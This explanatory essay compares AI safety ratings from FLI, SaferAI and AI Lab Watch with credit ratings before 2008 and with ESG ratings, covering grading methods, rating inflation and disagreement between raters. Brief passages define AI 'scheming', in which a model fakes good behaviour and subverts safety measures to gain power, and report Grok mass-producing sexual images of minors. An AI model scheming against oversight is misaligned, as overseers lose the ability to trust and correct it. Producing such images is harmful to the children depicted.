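# Credit Rating Agencies as a Model and a Warning for AI Safety Ratings

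## What are AI safety ratings, and how are they made?

An AI safety rating is a published grade or score that an outside body gives to an AI developer's safety practices. This comparison mostly concerns ratings from two nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, gives leading developers letter grades twice a year. SaferAI, a French organisation specialising in risk management, gives percentage scores to developers' safety frameworks. These frameworks are published policies on how a developer will identify and limit severe risks from its models.

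AI safety ratings and credit ratings are both meant to help people judge risks that someone else knows more about. An AI developer knows how its model behaved in testing, how well it guards the model against theft, and whether its managers would really delay a launch over a bad result. Customers, investors and governments know much less, though they carry part of the risk. Lenders are in the same position, because a borrower knows its own finances better than the buyers of its bonds do. Credit ratings developed in response, so that someone who cannot go through the books of a thousand borrowers can read a grade instead. They are an obvious model for AI safety ratings but an awkward one, because the agencies gave their top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

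A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower or a security is to repay, usually given as a letter grade from AAA down. A credit rating agency is a firm that issues these opinions. An ESG rating is a score of a company's environmental, social and governance conduct, or of the risks it runs in those areas. Under the issuer-pays model, the seller of a security pays for its rating, while under the investor-pays model, the users of ratings pay, usually by subscription. An unsolicited rating is one that the rated party neither requested nor paid for, such as the grades from FLI and SaferAI.

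### The FLI index

The fourth and current edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in July 2026, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), Mistral of France, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. FLI chose them based on their rank on a public leaderboard of model quality on 11 April 2026, their continued investment in frontier models, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia each have at least one entry. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but FLI kept it in for one more round.

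FLI's staff then gathered evidence on each company under 37 indicators, which they sort into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators) is about the tests a company ran on its current flagship model, and whether outsiders ran or checked any of them.
- Current Harms (nine) mixes results on public safety benchmarks with the company's record of serious incidents and its military work.
- Safety Frameworks (four) is about the published risk policy.
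- Existential Safety (four) is about plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability (four) is mostly about whistleblowing, the subject of three of its indicators.
- Information Sharing (ten) runs from publishing the standing instructions given to a chatbot to the company's stance on AI legislation.

Most of the evidence is public material up to 3 June 2026: the technical reports that companies release with their models, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results, interviews and press investigations. FLI also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on things they seldom disclose, such as their whistleblowing rules and their checks on models they use internally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the index began. A company that doesn't answer misses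 the chance to add favourable evidence. Answering is also one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, so the company looks worse on that indicator too.

For the Safety Frameworks domain, FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though FLI's own reviewers do the scoring. The two ratings are therefore not fully independent.

Seven outside experts grade the companies, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the governance researcher Robert Trager of Oxford. Each reads the evidence for the domains in their field and gives every company a letter grade in each of those domains. The standards are absolute, so in principle all nine companies could earn an A. FLI sets no weights on the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may care most about a missing independent audit and another about a weak bug-bounty programme. FLI averages the reviewers' grades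 to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or some gave Bs and others Ds.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
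| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

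Existential Safety has the lowest grades of any domain. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leaders, and placed them above the rest for their research record and their support of outside researchers. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a high grade for openness can make up for a low one here, as Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing does for its D+ for Existential Safety.

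The lowest grades often reflect a lack of published information. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework. On governance, reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

### Working out one grade

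FLI converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's six letters then give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55,

which is 0.11 short of the published 2.66. The likely reason is that FLI rounds letters down. On that reading each number on the scale is the lowest score that earns the letter, and a domain score of, say, 2.6 appears in the table as a C+. Averaging the letters throws away whatever lay above each boundary, while FLI averages the unrounded scores.

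FLI does not state this rule, but the numbers fit it well. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's Risk Assessment score as 2.54, which is closer to a B- than to a C+, but the table lists a C+. xAI's overall score of 0.65 is just under the 0.7 of a D- and counts as an F. Repeating the calculation for the other eight companies gives an average below the published score every time, as rounding down would produce. FLI's tables give OpenAI's 2.28 a C, but one passage of its text calls it a C+, which looks like a mistake.

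Two of the most quotable findings of the July edition, that no company beat a C+ and that three companies failed, depend on how FLI rounds scores to letter grades. Had it rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail. The decimal scores are safer to compare than the letter grades.

### Four editions

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covered six companies and had seven reviewers. It appeared in late 2024, in November according to the summary page of *AI Safety Index* (2026). The second edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), followed on 17 July 2025, and the third, covering eight companies, came out in December 2025. The Independent reported at the time that American companies scored highest and Chinese companies lowest. Mistral, a European company, has since been added and ranks last.

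Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's FLI grade stayed at C+, Google DeepMind's at C and Alibaba Cloud's at D-. Meta rose from D to D+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and Z.ai from D to D-, while xAI and DeepSeek both fell from D to F. FLI carried over 35 indicators from the previous edition and the panel hardly changed, so the grades are comparable up to a point. But the two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, are both in the Current Harms domain. Reviewers marked xAI down in that domain over reports that its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexual images of minors, so some of xAI's fall may come from a question FLI had not asked in that form before.

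### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's rating is narrower, covering only the text of a company's safety framework. It leaves out model reports, research papers and anything the company does without having promised it in the framework. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026. The scores below come from SaferAI's study of the twelve companies that published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where developers had pledged to write them. The study closed before Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy. FLI's reviewers have since criticised the company for retreating from an earlier promise to pause development unilaterally.

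The method has 65 weighted criteria, which SaferAI adapted from risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models the ways its systems could do harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and the measurable thresholds that follow. Risk treatment covers the safeguards. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who oversees them and who audits.

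Each criterion comes with a checklist. One, for example, requires the framework to state the greatest risk the company is willing to accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks or as economic damage for cyberattacks. The scorer then gives the criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A criterion gets 0% if the framework never mentions it and 25% if the framework addresses it in part, with few details. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency across companies.

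Anthropic's total is the average of its scores for identification (26%), analysis (21%), treatment (41%) and governance (49%), or 34.25%, which SaferAI reports as 34%. Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 of Abu Dhabi (whose framework SaferAI had helped to write) with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA each scored 16%, and the start-up Magic scored 11%. The Korean company Naver scored 10% and the Canadian developer Cohere 8%. Meta ranks just above DeepMind here but below it in FLI's ratings, because the two raters look at different things.

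These low percentages are measured against criteria that SaferAI calls aspirational. The criteria describe what mature industries do after decades of practice, and SaferAI does not present them as something an AI company could adopt immediately. It therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had already written for each criterion. That seems a better yardstick than 100% for how much a company could improve now.

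Unlike FLI, SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score and the passages it relied on, in more than 100,000 words of notes. A company that disagrees with a score can point to the sentence it disputes.

SaferAI's first edition, from October 2024, assessed all of a company's public documents, including model reports and research. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a new edition, SaferAI had moved to the 65 criteria and assessed only companies' frameworks. Anthropic then scored 35% and Google DeepMind 20%, both lower than the year before. Because the method changed, scores from 2024 are not comparable with those from later editions, and the drops do not show a decline in safety. For instance, Anthropic had described open-ended attempts to provoke bad behaviour from its models in a 2022 research paper. Such evidence could count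 under the old method, but under the new one it counts only if the framework commits the company to the practice.

### What the raters cannot check

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) concedes that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Because companies decide what to disclose, FLI also has trouble distinguishing developers with poor practices from those that say little about good ones. For the same reason, the index omits some important matters, such as spending on security to prevent model theft. FLI instead looks at how companies assess the cyber risks their models pose, which is a different subject. It adds that its focus on documents may undervalue a company's safety culture, and that benchmarks and known incidents probably understate the harm AI products already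 do.

SaferAI takes frameworks at face value, so a careful company with a thin document can score below a careless one with a thorough document. A written promise also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep it. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. SaferAI also checks whether a process exists on paper, not whether it is any good. A company can earn credit for setting a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it before release, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise to find anything. According to SaferAI, only an independent audit with access to internal records could tell these cases apart, and neither rater has that access.

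### Who uses the grades

The press makes heavy use of the AI Safety Index. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported the July results worldwide as a ranking with Anthropic on top. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cited them as evidence that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had put a durable replacement in place. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended the index to business buyers as a benchmark of how a supplier governs itself, but warned that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. That warning is right, but readers can easily forget it when they see a letter grade in a headline.

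There is less evidence that ratings influence investors and legislators. SaferAI says investors and regulators may look to safety frameworks for assurance, and FLI refers to policymakers who rely on its index. These statements describe intended readers and do not establish that a fund has moved money or a parliament has changed a bill because of a grade.

No law appears to attach a benefit to a good AI safety rating. Finance has a long history of regulatory reliance, in which laws use private ratings and a high grade brings a legal advantage. In AI, the law has so far influenced the ratings rather than the reverse. FLI gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant provisions in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and tells them to treat these as background, not as a marking scheme. SB 53 carries fines of up to $1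 million per violation, and SB 315 requires independent audits. An F from FLI damages a developer's reputation but leaves it with the same duties under these laws as a developer with a C+.

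## Why did credit ratings fail before 2008?

Early credit ratings were much like today's AI safety ratings. Borrowers had not asked for them, and no law rewarded a good grade. Over the next seventy years, regulators wrote the grades into law, and the agencies began charging the borrowers they graded. By the 2000s, a high grade was worth a great deal of money to the borrower who paid for it.

### From railroad manuals to issuer-pays

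In April 1909 John Moody, who published financial manuals for investors, began selling a book of letter grades for most of the railroad bonds listed in the United States. The railroads paid him nothing. He worked mainly from publicly available accounts, and his earlier manuals had included much of the same data.

*The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found evidence that Moody's grades affected bond prices even though the underlying data were already public. When Moody graded bonds lower than the market seemed to expect, their yields rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points relative to other bonds of the same grade, as investors wanted more compensation for holding them. The increase was about 3 to 5% of the average yield. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed substantially on the bonds Moody rated, a sign that traders worried less about dealing with someone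 better informed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the grades had these effects because simple letters helped investors who could not easily digest the accounts. They also point out that a rater can move a market and still turn out to be wrong.

By 1924 Moody had three competitors, all selling rating manuals to investors. In 1936, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, a federal bank regulator barred banks from buying bonds that the recognised manuals rated below "investment grade" (BBB or better on today's best-known scale). Insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, decided to use ratings to set how much capital brokers must hold. It feared that a bogus firm might sell AAA grades to anyone who paid, so it recognised three agencies: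 Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. It admitted only four more over the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the total to three.

Meanwhile, the agencies switched to charging issuers, the sellers of the bonds. Moody's made the change in 1970 and S&P in July 1974.

### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

The ratings that failed were mostly on securities built out of home loans. To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools a large number of mortgages and sells claims on the payments, called tranches. Holders of the senior tranche are paid first, and holders of the junior tranche take the first losses in return for a higher yield. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool that, before 2008, often consisted of the lower tranches of many mortgage securities. These tranches were typically rated BBB or A, and banks had found them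 hard to sell. The agencies then rated most of the CDO's own tranches AAA.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain how this is possible with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. Pool them and issue two $1 claims. The junior claim loses if either bond defaults. The senior claim loses only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim's risk is

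0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

If the bonds always default together, its risk is 10%, the same as that of either bond, and the pooling has achieved nothing. In between, with p for each bond's chance of default and ρ for the correlation (0 when defaults are independent, 1 when they coincide), the chance of losing both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If the bonds' defaults have a correlation of 0.2, the risk to the senior claim is 2.8%, nearly three times what it would be if defaults were independent. A rater could therefore judge each bond perfectly and still badly misjudge the senior claim.

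Junior claims can be pooled and divided in the same way. If each bond has a 10% chance of default and defaults are independent, the junior claim on a pair of bonds has a 19% chance of loss (1 − 0.9²). A new senior claim on two such junior claims, from separate pairs, has only a 3.6% chance of loss (0.19²), so under this assumption it is safer than any of the four underlying bonds. If the four bonds always default together or not at all, its chance of loss is also 10%.

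Senior claims on a pool of bonds also magnify mistakes about the individual bonds. Suppose each bond has a 20% chance of default but the rater estimates 10%. If the bonds are independent, the senior claim on two of them has a 4% chance of default, four times the estimate, and the most senior claim on three has eight times the estimated risk. In the agencies' older business of rating single companies, the same mistake would not have grown, and the agencies did not need to estimate correlations.

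The agencies accepted the banks' argument that combining BBB tranches from many mortgage pools would diversify the risk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* describes the assumption that good loans in one region would offset losses in another. When the housing market turned, large numbers of borrowers across the country defaulted at once.

### The size of the failure

Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crisis. In 2006 alone it gave that rating to 9,029 securities, more than 30 every working day, the commission's chairman said at a hearing covered in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Those 2006 securities were worth $869 billion, and 83% of them were later downgraded. A Senate inquiry looked only at securities backed by subprime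 loans (mortgages to borrowers with poor credit) and counted only downgrades to junk, meaning below investment grade. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, reported that 93% of the triple-A subprime securities issued in 2006 had been downgraded to junk, along with 91% of those issued in 2007.

A downgraded product does not necessarily default, though. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020) compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P had on these products in 2006 with how the products had fared ten years later.

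| Rating in 2006 | Mortgage securities in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime (the top grade) | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

Mandel, who defends the issuer-pays model, stresses that securities with higher grades defaulted less often. That is true, and it means the ratings did contain information. But mortgage securities defaulted far more often than their grades implied. In the historical record that Fitch used for its own CDO model, AAA corporate bonds defaulted 0.19% of the time over ten years. The top-rated mortgage securities defaulted at more than a hundred times that rate. An investor could still use the ratings to judge which of two mortgage securities was riskier, but a bank that set aside capital as if every AAA rating meant the same risk was badly exposed.

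According to Levin, the combined annual revenue of the three largest agencies rose during the boom from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. By 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from these products, compared with 32% from corporate bonds.

### Was issuer-pays the cause?

The agencies may have sold good grades to the banks that paid them. S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 is an unusually clean test of this, because Moody's already charged them and was rating the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' grades on corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's grades were higher while it was the only one of the two charging issuers. Once S&P charged them too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's grades rose only on bonds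 that were likely to bring larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category.

Higher grades may also be more accurate, because an issuer who hires an agency has reason to share confidential information, and a rater who knows more may rightly be more optimistic. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that after the switch, issuer-paid agencies predicted default more accurately and sooner, relative to agencies that investors paid. Their more optimistic grades also predicted higher profits. Bonsall interprets the findings of Jiang and colleagues as a result of this better information. The two studies' findings are compatible, since an agency can learn more from its clients and also inflate the grades of the most valuable ones. Neither study suggests that the switch in the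 1970s was a disaster, since a fifth of a category is much smaller than the difference between BBB and AAA.

Coffee (2011) notes in *Ratings Reform* that when agencies mainly rated corporate bonds, no single client brought in more than 1% of their business. By the 2000s, a few investment banks were bringing them deal after deal of mortgage securities. In 2007, six banks underwrote more than half of that market and twelve underwrote more than 80%, so a bank could credibly threaten to take a lot of work elsewhere.

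Such a bank could shop for ratings by choosing whichever agency offered the best grade. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites the testimony of Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a CDO rating team at Moody's and managed to refuse only one especially doubtful deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Shopping can inflate published grades even if every agency sticks to its standards, because the public sees only the ratings the bank chose. But AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single rating, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. If shopping were the only problem, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer.

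Griffin and colleagues argue that the agencies were catering, that is, loosening their own standards to match a more lenient competitor. They could see both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. Where Moody's model allowed a 10% larger AAA tranche than S&P's, S&P approved a tranche about 7% larger than its own model allowed. When S&P's assumptions were looser, Moody's adjusted by about 3.5%. Larger adjustments predicted more downgrades, whereas the adjusted deals should have performed better if the adjustments had reflected real factors that the models left out. Ratings shopping still mattered as a threat, since an agency has little reason to cater to a client who cannot go to a competitor.

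Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found a similar pattern across 916 CDOs at one top agency. The agency often approved a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported, and the excess tended to be largest where the model supported the smallest AAA tranche. In a draft of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2009) put the average excess at 12.1% of the deal. They estimated that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed its model and its published default standards. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, also compared two departments of one agency. The department that rated new deals used more favorable assumptions than the one that monitored existing deals, which had different financial incentives. Honest ignorance is a poor explanation for this difference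 because the more cautious view was available within the same firm.

More competition does not seem to fix this problem. A new agency has no track record, so it can offer issuers little besides higher ratings. According to Griffin and colleagues, a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn found that competition from Fitch in corporate bonds led Moody's and S&P to inflate their ratings, and rating quality fell.

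The best argument against blaming the fees is that S&P's ratings stayed generous after the fees had almost disappeared. Issuance of subprime bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that, so S&P had practically no new deals to win by being generous. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) reports that in July 2008 analysts at the bank UBS listed 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose all their principal. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade. All 257 did lose everything. Lucas, who has worked at both Moody's and UBS, concludes that S&P's analysts weren't good at judging credit.

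Lucas still faults the issuer-pays model, because in his account decades of selling to issuers had weakened those skills. An agency may also be slow to downgrade because doing so means admitting an earlier mistake. But his evidence makes it doubtful that banning issuer fees alone would have produced accurate ratings.

Charging investors also biases ratings. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* describes an experiment in which graduate business students played rating analysts. They rated a company higher when an important client stood to gain from its success, and lower when the client was betting against it. Coffee points out that, in practice, many investors also wanted generous ratings because a high rating let them hold risky securities with high yields.

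### Bad models, legal demand and weak liability

The agencies said in their defence that nobody could have foreseen the crisis. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive said that its AAA mortgage securities would have held up if the economy had not worsened in an "unprecedented and unanticipated way". This defence is partly right. Subprime and other new kinds of mortgage had spread so fast that the agencies had little data on how they performed in bad times, and bank regulators and investors trusted the same ratings. But some of the modelling was very weak. Coval and colleagues report that in March 2007 an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen to its ratings if house prices fell by 1 to 2% for an extended period, and Fitch replied that its models would break down completely.

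The agencies also knew more than their ratings reflected. In August 2006, an S&P employee wrote of "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud" in the mortgage industry. A month earlier, S&P had revised its model for mortgage securities to require 40% more protection against losses for BBB subprime tranches. S&P applied the new model to new deals but did not retest existing ratings, though doing so would probably have led to downgrades. Levin says that Moody's did the same. So the errors in the models were at least partly honest at first, and commercial interest then helped keep them in place.

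Regulators' reliance on ratings helps explain why buyers did not object to generous ones. A regulated lender had to hold capital worth 4% of an ordinary mortgage, but only 1.6% of a mortgage security rated AA or better. A generous rating therefore saved the buyer money even if the buyer doubted it. In 1995, a senior Moody's executive named McGuire warned the SEC that once the law uses ratings, issuers pay for "a license from a government", and an agency can keep selling licences after investors stop believing it. The Mercatus Center treats this regulatory use of ratings as the root of the problem. Coffee considers the conflict of interest more important, and doubts that opening the market to more agencies would help.

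Weak liability is the hardest cause to measure. The agencies described their grades as opinions, which let them claim the constitutional protection publishers have. A hedge fund sued after a CDO it had invested in collapsed within months of getting AAA ratings in 2007. Moody's and S&P dropped out of the case because the law did not allow private suits against them, even for reckless ratings, but the court told UBS, the bank behind the deal, to set aside $35 million. S&P paid $1.5 billion to settle a government lawsuit, but not until 2015.

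Issuers also paid for corporate bond ratings, regulators relied on them, and the agencies had the same legal protection, yet Coffee notes that the failure was largely limited to structured products such as mortgage securities and CDOs. The issuer-pays model helps explain why the faulty ratings tended to be too generous. A few powerful clients and new products whose risk depended on correlations the agencies had barely had to estimate before contributed more to the size of the errors.

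### What the reforms changed

Congress's main response, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, tried to reduce both the agencies' conflict of interest and the legal reliance on their ratings, and made more progress on the legal reliance. The Act removed credit ratings from federal financial regulation, and state insurance regulators stopped using them to set capital for mortgage securities. But officials still rely on ratings in some cases. When the Federal Reserve offered to buy corporate bonds during the 2020 pandemic, its rules on which bonds qualified referred to the recognised agencies' ratings.

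Attempts to increase competition helped less. A 2006 law had already made it easier for new agencies to win SEC recognition, and by 2023 ten agencies had it. Lucas reports that the Wall Street Journal examined 30,000 ratings and found that the big three's competitors tended to grade the same bonds higher. In 2010 the SEC also required issuers of structured products to share their data with agencies they had not hired. It hoped these agencies would publish unsolicited ratings that exposed inflated ones, but it probably got none, because no one was paying for the work.

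Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study other ways of paying the agencies, and the SEC's advisers were still discussing them in 2020. The issuer-pays model still dominates in 2026. In the most recent estimate, from 2023, Lucas put the agencies' rating income from issuers at about 20 times what investors paid them for research.

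## Do AI safety ratings measure safety, and what do ESG ratings suggest?

The failure of mortgage ratings was easy to measure because anyone could count the defaults. There is no comparable record to check AI safety ratings against. They mostly measure what developers publish and promise, and nobody has shown that developers with better grades cause less harm. The catastrophes that most worry the raters have not happened. Lesser accidents are few, and many would stay unknown unless the developer reported them.

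Like AI safety ratings, ESG ratings have no agreed outcome to check scores against. The first ESG rating agency opened in 1983, so researchers have had time to study what raters do without such a check.

### Why ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six prominent ESG raters gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores (1 if they rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated) averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The correlation between agencies' credit ratings is 0.99. ESG raters agreed least on governance, where the correlation averaged 0.30, and governance is much of what AI raters grade.

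Credit agencies all estimate roughly the same thing, the chance of default, and they work from accounting standards that have converged over a century. ESG raters have neither advantage. Part of their service is to interpret what good conduct means, and people's values differ. AI raters likewise have to interpret what safety means. Mistral complained to Axios that FLI's index penalises open-weight models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. It added that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is also a risk. Several of FLI's reviewers have warned publicly about advanced AI and presumably weigh these risks differently. Unlike a dispute about creditworthiness, which defaults would eventually settle, this one depends partly on values.

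To find out where the disagreement came from, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category. They then split the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope (38%): one rater counts lobbying, for example, and another ignores it.
- Measurement (56%): both raters grade labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
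- Weight (6%): the raters differ on how much each category should count.

Agreeing on weights would therefore reduce the disagreement very little. The share of disagreement from each source depends on how broad the categories are. If only identical indicators counted as the same subject, the six raters would have no subjects in common, and all their disagreement would be about scope. But a second set of categories, taken from an accounting standards board, gave similar results.

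The study also found a halo effect, in which a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Anthropic leads five of FLI's six domains, which could reflect a halo or better practices. FLI assigns reviewers to domains by expertise, which should limit any halo, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it does.

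### Rewritten scores and the EU's response

A rater can also easily change its old scores, because there is no outcome to check them against. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) compared two downloads of the 2011 to 2017 company ESG scores from Refinitiv, a data company, one made in September 2018 and the other in September 2020. Between those dates, Refinitiv had announced a new method and applied it to old scores as well as new ones. The median score was 18% lower in the second download, and only 70% of the entries in the top tenth were the same.

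Companies with high environmental and social scores in the original data did not have higher stock returns afterwards. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with annual returns 0.94 percentage points higher. An investor testing a strategy on the rewritten data would have seen a profit that nobody could have earned from the original scores.

Refinitiv had given half marks to companies that did not report on certain measures, and its new method gave them zero, which was a reasonable change. AI raters face the same choice when a developer publishes nothing. But over six weeks in early 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed again without any announcement, although the underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies. The study suggests a motive, since Refinitiv sells to investors, who prefer scores that predict returns. The changes are consistent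 with that motive but do not prove it. A Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the allegation of unannounced changes, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which has applied since 2 July 2026, addresses some of this. According to *ESG Rating Providers*, a page from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, existing raters have until 2 November to apply for authorisation, and small ones face lighter rules for three years. Raters must publish their methods and main assumptions. They must score environmental, social and governance matters separately or disclose the weights they use to combine them. They may change a rating only in line with the published method, and must keep for five years the records needed to reconstruct it. A company gets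 two working days' notice before its first rating so that it can point out factual errors, but it may not influence the method or the result.

The regulation lets raters choose their methods, on the grounds that variety serves users and promotes competition. Two raters can therefore comply fully and still disagree about the same company. Berg (2025), in a later article also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, expects the disagreement to persist because ESG has no single measurable outcome. He favours standard disclosures by companies but warns that regulating how raters interpret them could hinder innovation.

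The rules exempt nonprofits that publish ratings free of charge, so they would probably not apply to FLI or SaferAI even if AI safety counted as a social or governance matter. Full disclosure would be easy for SaferAI but harder for FLI because its reviewers choose their own weights.

### How far three AI raters agree

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch graded the same five AI companies within a few days of each other. AI Lab Watch is a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who is mainly concerned with existential catastrophe. It covers seven categories and gives the most weight to risk assessment (27%) and to preventing "scheming" (21%), in which a model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power. The table combines all three sets of scores, with SaferAI's as TIME reported them.

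| Company | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st) | 35% (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 18% (5th) | 3% (5th) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 22% (3rd) | 5% (4th) |

A rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the companies in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. For n companies the formula is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. FLI and SaferAI agree on Anthropic and OpenAI, differ by one place on Google DeepMind and xAI, and differ by two on Meta. So S is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and the correlation is

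1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7.

The same calculation gives 0.8 for FLI and AI Lab Watch, and 0.7 for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

These correlations look better than the ESG average of 0.54, but that average compares the scores of 924 companies, and five companies are too few to show much. Of the 120 ways to rank five companies, 14 have a correlation of 0.7 or higher with any given ranking, so two raters who ranked the companies at random would agree this well about 12% of the time. Much of the agreement also comes from Anthropic's first place. Without Anthropic, the three correlations fall to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. Small changes in a score matter too. If SaferAI had given Google DeepMind three more points, SaferAI's correlation with each of the other raters would have been 0.9.

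Meta ranks above xAI on AI Lab Watch only because of its category weights. The two companies have identical scores in five of the seven categories. Meta scores 28% for supporting safety research and xAI scores 0%, while xAI scores 28% for sharing information about risks and Meta scores 0%. Safety research counts for 14% of the total and information sharing for 8%. Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls".

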